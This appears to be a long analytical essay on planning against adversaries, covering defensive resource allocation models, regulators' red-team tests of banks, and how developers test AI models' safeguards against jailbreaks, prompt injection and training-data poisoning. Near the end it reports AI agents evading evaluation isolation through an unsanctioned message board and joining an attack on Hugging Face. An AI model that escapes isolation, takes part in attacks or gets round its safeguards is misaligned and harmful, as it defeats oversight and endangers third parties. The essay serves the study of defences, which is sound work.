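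An attacker who sees this plan will strike A and do 100 of damage. To prevent that, the defender should move money to A until the two sites would suffer equally. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, give the formula

xᵢ = (bᵢ − θ) / aᵢ, or 0 if bᵢ is below θ

where xᵢ is the spending on site i, bᵢ the damage there without any defence, aᵢ the reduction per unit and θ the damage left at every defended site. The defender chooses θ so that the spending adds up to the budget. Here (100 − θ)/5 + (80 − θ)/4 = 10, so θ is about 66.7, with 6.7 units spent on A and 3.3 on B.

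The table compares these plans with the common practice of dividing money in proportion, in this case to what each site could lose.

| Plan | Units on A / B | Damage left at A / B | Expected loss from the storm | Loss to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For chance | 0 / 10 | 100 / 40 | 58 | 100 |
| In proportion | 5.6 / 4.4 | 72.2 / 62.2 | 65.2 | 72.2 |
| For an attacker | 6.7 / 3.3 | 66.7 / 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

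Dividing the budget in proportion is a compromise and isn't the best plan for either threat. The best plan against an attacker may still leave some sites with nothing. A third site that stood to lose 60 would get nothing, because an attacker would still do more damage at A or B. If the budget were only 4 units, all of it should go to A.

Ranked lists also work better for this problem than for a network. Golany and colleagues prove that with one kind of resource, a defender whose budget grows never has to take money away from a site. With two kinds, such as guards and cameras, the defender sometimes has to take money away from a site as the budget grows.

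The plan works whether or not the attacker can see the defences. If the attacker cannot see them, in equilibrium it strikes A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9, so the defender gains nothing by moving money between the sites. Woo's insurance model used the same condition. B is the likelier target, even though less would be lost there, because defensive spending does less good at B. The calculation produces these probabilities without using how often storms hit either site.

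By 2014, the Monterey researchers were applying worst-case planning to accidents as well. In *Assessing and Improving Operational Resilience of Critical Infrastructures and Other Systems*, Alderson, Brown and Carlyle (2014) measure a system's resilience by the worst loss of function from any event on a list, deliberate or accidental. This is sensible when nobody can estimate how likely the accidents are, but otherwise it ignores useful information. At the two sites, a defender who faces only the storm and prepares for the worst case expects to lose 66.7 instead of 58.

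### The price of assuming a perfect attacker

DHS's reply to its critics applies to these models too, since no real attacker knows everything and few simply want the most damage. Brown and colleagues call their assumptions "strong but prudent" because an attacker with worse information cannot do more harm than the model predicts. This is correct for any given defence if the analysts have not underestimated the attacker's resources and have measured the right kind of damage. An attack on a famous building, for example, may hardly affect the power supply but do great harm that a model of the grid leaves out.

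Brown and colleagues handle uncertainty about the attacker's resources by solving the model for attackers of different sizes, but they have no similar remedy for uncertainty about the attacker's aims. Alderson and colleagues prefer to assume that the attacker wants whatever hurts the defender most. Otherwise they would have to rely on experts' beliefs about the attacker's real aims, and they consider those beliefs impossible to validate.

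Even if the prediction is safe, preparing for it may be wasteful, as with the drug for the deadliest agent in the bioterrorism example. An attacker determined to strike B for political reasons would do 66.7 of damage under the plan for an attacker but only 40 under the plan for chance. The defender therefore has to consider how likely the attacker is to respond to the defences. If that probability is q, and otherwise the sites face the same odds as in the storm, the expected loss is 58 + 42q under the plan for chance and 66.7 under the plan for an attacker. The plan for an attacker is therefore better once q exceeds about 21%.

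Real figures for American cities lead to a similar result. In *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, Shan and Zhuang (2013) divided a federal security budget of $675 million among 47 urban areas, using estimates of the property each could lose. They assumed that spending reduces an attack's chance of success, with diminishing returns. In one version, each $100 million spent on a city cuts the remaining chance by 63%.

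Suppose the government believes that attackers will choose between New York and Chicago at random, whatever the defences. It should spend about $400 million on New York and the rest of its budget on Chicago, which cuts the expected loss from an attack on either city to about $7.5 million. A strategic attacker would then attack San Francisco and do $57 million of damage. If the government plans for a strategic attacker, it should defend six cities, which reduces the expected loss from an attack on any one of them to about $21 million. The second plan is better unless the chance that the attacker ignores the defences is above 73%.

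That was the lowest threshold in Shan and Zhuang's main cases. It fell to 58% when they varied the budget, and they acknowledge that it can drop below 50% in extreme cases. They also assumed that the government knows exactly how the unresponsive attackers choose, which favours the plan they were arguing against. But in most of the main cases those attackers struck only the most valuable cities, which a strategic plan protects anyway. In the others, the attackers were equally likely to strike any of the 47 cities, and the two plans did equally well. If the unresponsive attackers preferred small towns, planning for a strategist would look worse.

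An attacker can choose how much effort to make as well as which target to attack, as in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (Zhuang and Bier, 2007). Stronger defences may lead the attacker to make less effort, because the attack has become less worthwhile, or more effort, to make up for the lower chance of success. If the attacker makes more effort, the defences give less protection than expected, and the money may do more good spent on flood defences. *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* (Zhang, Zhuang and Jose, 2017) found that if an attacker likes to take risks, the defender should give more protection to the targets that attacker values most.

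### Simulating thousands of possible attackers

In adversarial risk analysis, as in some of the methods that Merrick and Parnell compared, experts estimate what attackers want and believe instead of what they will do. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua reject the usual game theory assumption that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, because both sides in counterterrorism try to hide them. Instead, the defender gives a range for each estimate, and a computer draws thousands of possible attackers from those ranges and works out what each would do. If 30% of them would attack a certain target, the defender uses 30% as the probability of that attack. The defender repeats the simulation for each defence that the attacker can see.

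Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to an invented example about air marshals, armed officers who travel undercover. The government puts marshals on every flight or on none, and terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing which. The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces terrorists who can work through its decision from its own point of view. It is less sure how any others reason, but thinks they expect marshals. In simulations of 10,000 attackers of each kind, 84% of the first kind and 39% of the second attempted a hijacking, so the probability of an attempt is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75.

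On the government's scale of outcomes, where higher is better, having marshals then scores 74.0 and having none scores 45.9. If the probability is p, having marshals scores 80 − 8p and having none scores 100 − 72p, so marshals are the better choice whenever p is above about 31%. The experts could therefore be badly wrong about terrorists' aims and still recommend the right policy.

Their other worked example shows what a defender can gain by giving up the worst-case guarantee. The defender has secretly divided its guards equally between two sites, and an attack on a site fails with a probability equal to that site's share of the guards. The defender thinks the attacker overestimates the number at site 1. The defender can move guards, but the attacker will see how many move. The best choice is to move 15% of all the guards from site 1 to site 2, leaving 35% at site 1 and 65% at site 2. In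 simulations, 94% of attackers still think site 2 is weaker and strike there. An attack therefore fails about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if the guards stay where they are.

But if the defender is wrong about what the attacker believes, the attacker may strike site 1, where an attack fails only 35% of the time. A planner who wanted to limit the worst case would keep the guards equally divided. Moving them is better only if the attacker is more likely to strike site 2 than site 1, and the defender may have good intelligence about that.

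The method also leads to a regress. To predict what the attackers will do, the defender has to estimate what they expect the defender to do, which depends on what they think the defender expects of them, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information to add. They then assume that every possibility at the next level is equally likely and check whether a different assumption would change the decision. If it would, the defender needs more intelligence before relying on the answer. Rios and Rios Insua acknowledge that real problems, with hundreds of possible decisions, would require approximations to be solvable.

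### Attackers who think only a few steps ahead

People seldom follow such a regress very far. In cognitive hierarchy theory, a level-0 player chooses at random or by a simple rule, and players at each higher level choose the best response to the levels below. Suppose an attacker cannot see the defences at sites A and B and assumes that the defender has spent 5 units on each. An attack would then do damage of 75 at A or 60 at B, so the attacker chooses A. A defender who foresees this can put all 10 units on A and limit the damage to 50, compared with 66.7 under the cautious plan. But an attacker who thinks one step further will strike B and do damage of 80. Putting everything on A therefore has lower expected damage than the cautious plan only if the defender is at least 44% sure that the attacker will stop at the first step.

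Researchers have so far tested parts of this idea more on defenders than on attackers. In *Bounded Reasoning*, Aref, Wei and Mandayam (2026) had 80 people defend a simulated computer network against a level-0 attacker, a program that learned from its own results without modelling the defender. In each of 40 rounds, the defender picked one of six points to protect and the program picked one to attack. Half the participants saw probabilities calculated from the attacker's current strategy. They protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for the others, a difference that chance could easily explain.

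The experiment could have missed a modest benefit because it was large enough to detect only fairly big effects, the program attacked mostly at random in the early rounds, and participants chose which version to play. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that better forecasts of attacks automatically lead to better defence. The experiment showed more clearly that participants were about 21 percentage points more likely to protect the same point again after a success than after a failure. An attacker who noticed this could strike the point that a defender had just guarded without success.

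## Red-team tests of banks

The program that attacked the simulated network could learn only from its own results, whereas people who want to break into a real bank can study its staff, suppliers and software for months beforehand. Supervisors in Britain and the European Union find out how well a bank would cope by having a red team of professional testers attack its live systems without warning most of its staff. A bank that designed its own geopolitical scenario for the European Central Bank (ECB) in 2026 may also have to face such a team.

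### CBEST, TIBER-EU and the EU's legal requirement

UK regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. In the EU, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out a common procedure that national authorities can choose to adopt.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer failures and cyberattacks in finance, requires many large institutions to undergo these tests, which it calls threat-led penetration tests. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system, and a threat-led one imitates the methods of particular real attackers. The large banks that the ECB supervises directly must undergo one at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025).

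*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and closely follows TIBER-EU. It covers systemically important banks and the largest insurers, exchanges and payment companies, although authorities can exempt an institution whose risks do not justify a test.

### From a critical service to a repair plan

A test begins with the services whose failure would do the most harm, such as making payments. Under CBEST, the regulator proposes these services, while in the EU the bank selects them and an authority approves the list. Each computer system behind a service then gets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. A flag might be to read confidential records, alter them or shut the system down.

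An outside company gathers intelligence for the attack. Its analysts search for leaked passwords, badly protected servers and anything employees have posted online that a fraudster could use. They also study which criminals or foreign governments might attack the bank, and how those groups work. They use these findings to write attack scenarios, and the bank chooses at least three under the EU rules.

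In the EU, the testers then attack for at least 12 weeks. The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* suggests about 14 weeks, in a project that takes 9 to 12 months on average. Only a small control team inside the bank knows about the test, so the staff who defend its systems, called the blue team, respond as they would to a real attack. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, so they can try the next stage.

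The EU rules require the blue team and the testers to go through the attack together step by step after it is over. They also discuss or try out routes that the testers did not have time to cover. The bank then writes a repair plan, which must include the root cause of each weakness.

Banks do not pass or fail these tests. A grade would give them a stronger reason to arrange an easy test, though they are tempted to do so even without one. CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that a bank has kept vulnerable systems out of the test or warned its defenders.

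### Looking for any path that works

A red-team test has the same starting point as a reverse stress test, since the people running it define the failure first and work back to a cause. But the testers have to make their scenario happen. In the notation used for the invented bank, where L(s) is the loss in scenario s, F the failure level and c(s) the attack cost, their problem is:

- Red team: find any s with L(s) ≥ F and c(s) ≤ B.

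B is the team's total budget of money, time and skill. The team can stop at the first scenario within that budget that makes the bank fail, whether or not another scenario is more likely or needs fewer resources.

Suppose a red team at the invented bank has a budget of 10. The most likely breaking scenario, (2.5, 2), costs 12, which is more than the team can spend. The team might instead find (0.5, 6), which combines a small change in interest rates with large withdrawals. This causes a loss of 2 × 0.5 + 6 = 7, just enough to break the bank, and costs 4 × 0.5 + 6 = 8. The team has missed the cheapest attack, which uses withdrawals alone and costs 7, but the bank now knows that an attacker can break it with 8.

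A successful test therefore puts an upper limit on the resources an attacker needs, without requiring a probability model. If the testers reached the flag, the path exists, however unlikely it seemed beforehand. If the control team gave the testers a leg-up, such as a password, the bank has to add the resources a real attacker would need to get it.

The bank can still waste this information by fixing only the path the testers used, much as the cautious planner did with the power grid. For example, if testers found a password in a spreadsheet, the bank might just delete the file, but giving staff a secure place to keep passwords would close many more paths. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), its latest annual summary of findings, warns that quick fixes often leave the underlying weakness in place.

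Reaching a flag is also a different kind of failure from the one in the ECB's capital exercise, which specified a loss of capital. Testers who reach the payment system have shown that they could interfere with it, but someone else has to work out what the interference would cost and whether it could threaten the bank's solvency.

### Plausibility in the choice of attackers

Testers cannot imitate every possible attacker in 14 weeks, so someone has to choose among them, and plausibility again guides the choice. The CBEST guide tells the intelligence company to focus on "what is probable rather than theoretically possible" and to profile the threats with the highest scores. The EU rules similarly call for scenarios based on the attackers with the "highest threat severity scores". Severity can include damage as well as likelihood. Private Banker International reported that Andrew Gracie of the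 Bank of England described CBEST as testing the attacks with the most potential, "combining probability and impact".

This choice could decide the result at the invented bank. Suppose the intelligence company finds that everyone who attacked similar banks did so by moving interest rates, and the red team has to imitate them. An attack through interest rates alone costs 14, so a team with a budget of 10 will fail. The bank's managers may conclude that it can withstand an attacker with that budget, even though the attacker could ruin it for 7 by spreading rumours.

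Real tests are less rigid than this, partly because much of the intelligence is about the bank itself. If the analysts find a badly protected server, they build it into a scenario, even if no known group has attacked one like it. This is closer to judging how easy an attack would be than how often similar attacks have happened. The testers can also improvise once the attack begins. Under TIBER-EU, the scenarios are not a "prescriptive playbook", and testers who meet an obstacle should find another way to the flag.

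The CBEST guide says that basing scenarios on evidence about real attackers also helps the bank justify spending money on repairs afterwards. Managers could more easily dismiss a break-in if the testers had used a method that no criminal was known to have tried.

But the choice of which attacker to imitate still limits the search. A team that imitates thieves will look for ways to move money, and may pay little attention to a weakness that would let someone corrupt the bank's records. A profile based on old cases may also be out of date if criminals have since switched methods.

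TIBER-EU partly allows for this with a "scenario-X", which need not come from a known threat and can use methods that the analysts expect but nobody has seen yet. If the plan does not include one, the testers can turn an existing scenario into a scenario-X during the attack, provided the control team and the authority's test manager agree. The EU rules allow at most one such scenario per test and require none. The limit prevents a bank from filling its test with exotic attacks that are unlikely to succeed, but a minimum of one would do more to expose weaknesses that the intelligence company had ruled out.

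Another reason for caution is that the bank influences which scenarios are tested. Under the EU rules, the head of the control team, who works for the bank, selects the scenarios. An authority has to approve the report that contains them, which should prevent an obviously soft selection. The selection also takes into account whether the testers think a scenario is feasible, so a scenario can be dropped because it is hard to test, even if a real attacker could easily carry it out.

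### What British testers keep finding

The Bank of England's latest summary covers 13 assessments in 2025 of banks, insurers, asset managers and the companies that run financial markets. The testers most often imitated highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The most common scenarios involved breaking in through a supplier, tricking staff or abusing an insider's access.

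Many of the weaknesses the testers exploited were basic. Some institutions had not installed security updates or had set up their systems inconsistently. Staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders, and many accounts had more access than their owners needed. Once inside, the testers could sometimes move easily between systems that should have been separate, while poorly adjusted monitoring missed the early stages of the attack.

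Some helpdesks in the tests did little to check who was calling. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which contributed to the summary, says the criminal group Scattered Spider has exploited the same weakness in real attacks by persuading helpdesk staff to reset passwords.

These findings fit the idea that attackers look for the easiest method. A foreign intelligence service may have an expensive tool for exploiting an unknown software flaw, but it has no reason to use it on a bank where a phone call is enough. The testers' 14-week deadline for reaching a flag probably adds to the effect, since it also encourages them to choose quick methods.

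The summary counts 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. The count leaves out failed tactics, and a single break-in uses many tactics in succession, so it is not a success rate. The summaries also can't show whether individual banks are improving. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) "again" stressed basic security practices, but the institutions making the same mistakes may have been different each year.

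### What failed attempts prove

One success proves that a path exists, but no number of failures can prove that there is none. Failures can, however, put an upper limit on how often an attack would succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

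(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If the true success rate were above the bound, n failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper bound | Approximation 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

A bank whose testers fail in all three scenarios has therefore learned little about its overall chances, because the result is consistent with the testers having a success rate as high as 63%. Someone testing an AI model can make 300 attempts in an afternoon. With three scenarios every three years, a bank would need 300 years to collect 300 failures, and it would have replaced its systems many times by then.

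The formula requires attempts to be independent, so a bank can't reach a larger number by counting each copy of a fraudulent email as an attempt. If the testers send the same email to 300 employees and a filter blocks it, all 300 copies fail for the same reason and provide about as much evidence as a single attempt. A second team with different habits would add more information than another 300 copies. The Bank of England encourages institutions to change testing companies between assessments, partly to bring in different techniques.

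Even 300 independent failures are evidence only about attackers who behave like the testers. Suppose 5% of real attackers would use a method the team never tried. In the worst case, that method always works, so the upper bound on the overall success rate rises from 1% to about 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 6%. If attackers can work out which method the team left out, all of them may choose it, and the 300 failures then put no limit on their success rate.

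A low success rate may also be poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that is a realistic threat depends on what the attacker must spend or risk on each attempt. Sending another email takes almost no money or effort, but a failed attempt to bribe an employee may end in an arrest.

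### Attackers with more time and fewer rules

The guides for CBEST and TIBER-EU acknowledge that real attackers may prepare for months and can ignore the legal and ethical limits that testers respect. Extra time alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If a team has a 10% chance of reaching a flag in 12 weeks, an equally skilled group that continues for 48 weeks has a 34% chance, assuming its chance in each 12-week period stays at 10% regardless of earlier failures.

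The EU rules also require an external red team to have a manager with at least five years' experience and two more testers with at least two years each. These requirements are sensible for people working on live payment systems, but a government attacking a bank can assign far more people.

Testers also have to stop before they do serious harm. The EU rules forbid them to destroy equipment without authorisation, make uncontrolled changes to data or deliberately interrupt a critical service. Under CBEST, they can reach a position from which they could launch a destructive attack, and stop there. The bank then knows that an attacker could get that far, but not how well it would recover from the damage. Some attacks may fall outside CBEST, including physical ones and those that flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

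The Bank of England notes that insiders may act under coercion. Testers cannot threaten employees as a criminal could. For an insider scenario, the control team can instead give the testers a real user's account and see what they can do with it. This tests the defences inside the network, but not how hard it would be to recruit or coerce someone.

In other ways, a red team has an easier job than a real attacker. The bank can give the testers information about its systems, and they do not risk prison. If the blue team catches them, the control team can let the test continue, whereas real intruders might have to start again. TIBER-EU tries to keep this help realistic by limiting the information to what an advanced attacker could have found with more time. Still, a successful test may overstate the danger from attackers who lack that time or cannot risk being caught.

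The European Systemic Risk Board's *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (June 2026) reported that the most advanced AI models can turn a software flaw into a working attack in minutes or hours, which used to take experts days or weeks. The board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system, expects attackers' costs to fall and thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders for the next few years.

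Red teams can also use AI if they can get access to it. The board points out that the leading developers are outside the EU and that several have worried about giving the public unrestricted access to their upcoming models. It also expects criminals to obtain comparable models eventually, perhaps by theft. If criminals get them before testers do, red teams will be imitating attackers who are weaker than the real ones. The board says it will consider whether testing frameworks need to reflect these developments. A bank that kept its testers out in 2025 may not face another red team until 2028, and the 2025 result is weak evidence of how the bank would fare against attackers using tools that did not exist then.

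## Testing the safeguards on AI models

Anyone with an account can try to get past an AI model's safeguards on the day the model comes out, so developers test the safeguards before release and keep testing them afterwards. In a fixed test, they send the model a prepared set of harmful requests and count how many it answers. In an adaptive test, people or programs keep changing their approach until they get past the safeguards or run out of time. A good score on a fixed test is a poor guide to how the model will do in an adaptive one, because the prepared requests are based on what people have tried before, and someone misusing the model can try something else.

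### How developers layer safeguards

Developers train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each request and the model's planned answer and can block either. Slower measures include searching past conversations for signs of misuse and banning accounts. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a weaker model answered any request that the classifiers caught. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos, the same model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the versions released in November.

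Adding layers of safeguards makes a harmful request less likely to get an answer. If the model wrongly answers 10% of harmful requests, and a classifier misses 10% independently of the model's mistakes, only 1% get through both. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. Probabilistic risk assessment multiplies failure rates in the same way for equipment that breaks by chance, but a misuser chooses requests deliberately. Someone who can keep trying needs only one request from the 1%. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that even several layers can be vulnerable to attacks designed to break each of them.

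Stricter classifiers let fewer harmful requests through, but they also block more harmless requests from ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, with a larger "safety margin" than in any earlier launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on any test of its safeguards, so a perfect score means little unless the false alarm rate is also reported.

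### What a score on a fixed set leaves out

Fixed tests are easy to repeat, and they show whether a new model does worse than the last one on the same requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests for hacking misuse, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model's classifiers reached the top of the scale on the company's fixed test of harmful hacking requests. A better safeguard would therefore get the same score on that test.

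A developer can test a model only on requests that people have already made or that experts have thought of. The score is an average over those requests, so common kinds count for more than rare ones, as in a plausibility ranking. Suppose a test contains 100 requests that the model should refuse. Ninety take a familiar form, and the model answers 1% of them. The other 10 take an unusual form, and it answers half. The model scores about 94%, but an adversary who can put a request in either form will choose the unusual one and succeed half the time.

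A misuser can improve their odds by trying repeatedly. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten requests would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Learning from each refusal could raise that chance further.

Bengio and colleagues report a similar gap for prompt injections, which are inputs written to get past a model's safeguards. Success rates fell slightly over time, but skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. If every try had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed 6.7% of the time. A developer who allowed one try could then report that the safeguards stopped 93% of attacks, while a developer who allowed ten would report 50% for the same model.

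Developers collect known attacks and train the model to resist them. This can widen the gap between the model's score on those attacks and its resistance to new ones, because it raises the score without necessarily making new attacks harder to find. Bengio and colleagues found that attackers routinely devise new attacks that work on models trained this way.

### Anthropic's bounty programme and later tests

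For its best-known adaptive test, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers. It recruited them through HackerOne, a platform where companies offer rewards to people who report security flaws. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way past the safeguards that works across many harmful requests. They were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. An automated grader checked how detailed the answers were.

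The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), and nobody found a universal jailbreak. As with the banks' red teams, a run of failures can only put an upper limit on the success rate. If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour of work, we can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than one per 1,575 hours. That was a strong result for the time, but if 10,000 people with the same skills each spent an hour on the released model, they could still find about six.

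The number of hours testers spent is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs, calibrated against the testers' own reports, and they warn that this may make the total too high, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a later version, again relied on testers to report how long each jailbreak took to develop. To avoid counting people who had joined for other reasons, it excluded queries from anyone whose requests the classifiers rarely refused.

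Testers also need a rule for what counts as success. In the later test, a jailbreak had to earn at least half the score of a model with no safeguards. Without an agreed rule, the developer and the attacker can both claim success. For example, a researcher claimed to have got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, Eduard Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek. Anthropic was judging its own product, though it may well have been right.

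By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting fixed and adaptive tests side by side. In one adaptive test of Fable 5.1, an AI model played the attacker. It could call the guarded model up to 400 times, see when a safeguard had blocked it, and return to an earlier point to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5 had.

Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers produced a complete working attack with the help of a weaker model, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask 200 harmful or borderline questions and got useful information on two, both borderline. These results are encouraging, but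 74 hours without a success is still consistent with a success rate as high as one every 25 hours.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. That time is a better estimate of the effort a successful attack requires than the percentage of requests a model blocks.

The UK AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers needed 10 minutes to get around the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get around the later system's, about 40 times as long.

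That improvement was far from general. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team, puts the time at about 30 minutes for some companies' latest models and five hours for others'. Even on one well-defended model, testers needed only about 10 minutes for some requests outside the protected categories. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack, which depended mostly on how much work the company had put into its defences. Models whose weights anyone can download were particularly hard to protect, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot repair the downloaded copies.

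In 2026, the institute's testers got past the safeguards against hacking on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that their jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. For GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some of them within hours, according to the security company Penligent. The six-hour figure for GPT-5.5 isn't comparable with the earlier seven-hour figure, which was for biological requests rather than hacking.

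Bengio and colleagues cite some evidence that getting round safeguards is becoming cheaper relative to building and maintaining them. This can be true even if experts need more time to get round them, as long as developers' spending rises faster. In the month before it launched Fable 5, for instance, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards. But their main example concerns attackers who tamper with a model's training data, where as few as 250 malicious documents can plant a hidden fault. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because tampering with training data requires a different kind of access from typing a request.

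Expert time is only part of the cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work would cost $1,400, which organised criminals could easily afford. To find out whether a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to bypass protects anyone, a developer needs to know who might misuse the model, how long they would keep trying, and what they could do with the answers.

### A safety case based on attack cost

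*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could combine these estimates. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's hypothetical developer wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm per year by helping novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

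Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Testers then try to get the guarded assistant to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time. When a tester would have triggered a ban, the developer adds the delay it would have caused to the tester's recorded time, because enforcing the ban would waste the tester's time. A separate team measures that delay.

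The developer then converts the delay into risk. Let a be the number of serious attempts to cause harm each year, D the damage if one succeeds, f(t) the distribution of how long people are willing to work on an attempt, and p(t) the chance of success after time t. The expected annual damage is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Safeguards change p(t) by making people slower:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

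Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number a person would make per week with an unguarded assistant, and E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards to have r requests answered. If a novice would reach a 5% chance of success after five weeks with an unguarded assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes ten weeks, the novice needs 15 weeks to reach 5%.

The developer compares the risk with the guarded assistant to the risk with no assistant. As printed, the paper's formula for the risk with no assistant uses the success curve for people with the unguarded assistant. Any safeguards would then pass, because slowing people down can never make the guarded assistant riskier than the unguarded one. The formula should instead use the curve for people without AI help, which the paper defines.

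An invented example shows how delay affects risk. Suppose 20 novices make an attempt each year, and none would succeed without AI. With an unguarded assistant, each week of work adds one percentage point to a novice's chance of success. Twelve of them give up after 5 weeks, six after 15 weeks and two after 40. Once novices find a universal jailbreak, they have full access.

| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Expected successes, 5-week group | 15-week group | 40-week group | Total per year |
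|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.30 |
| 7 hours | 0.58 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 2.27 |
| 10 weeks | 0 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If the developer must keep expected successes below one per year, safeguards that take ten weeks to get past are good enough. Safeguards that take seven hours reduce the risk by only about 1.5%, assuming a 40-hour week. Increasing the time from 10 minutes to 7 hours is a great improvement for the people building the safeguards but makes very little difference to an attacker prepared to work for months.

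For the main calculation, the developer needs to estimate only how much work it takes to find a jailbreak, not how likely anyone is to think of a particular one. But plausibility still affects what the developer tests, since the experts write their requests after identifying the "most plausible threat vectors". Clymer and colleagues recognise that a representative set of requests is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. They suggest testing requests that should be especially easy to get answered, so that if testers fail on those, misusers will probably fail on the rest.

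The argument also assumes that the assistant can cause serious harm only by helping novices, which won't be true of every model. Anthropic judged that the model behind Fable 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. AI agents can also choose ways around restrictions themselves. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during an evaluation communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

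### How testers compare with misusers

The safety case requires testers who are, on average, more competent than the novices, with at least the same resources and a strong incentive to succeed. If the testers meet this requirement, novices will need longer than they do, so the testers' time is a cautious estimate of the novices' time. The UK AI Security Institute's testers seem to meet it easily. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models, and switched off some protections so they could examine the others. The institute's experts developed one attack in seven hours, and the institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar one.

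The value of safeguards depends heavily on how much longer novices take than experts to get past them. In the example, safeguards that delay a novice by seven hours are almost useless, but a delay of ten weeks removes three-fifths of the risk. A developer that uses the experts' time for novices will underestimate its safeguards, perhaps by a lot. If it assumes instead that novices need 50 times as long, it would need evidence for that number, which tests with experts alone cannot provide.

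A novice with money could also hire an expert. At $200 an hour, $30,000 buys 150 hours of work, if the novice can find an expert who is willing. Clymer and colleagues partly allow for this by giving testers money to buy jailbreaks on the black market.

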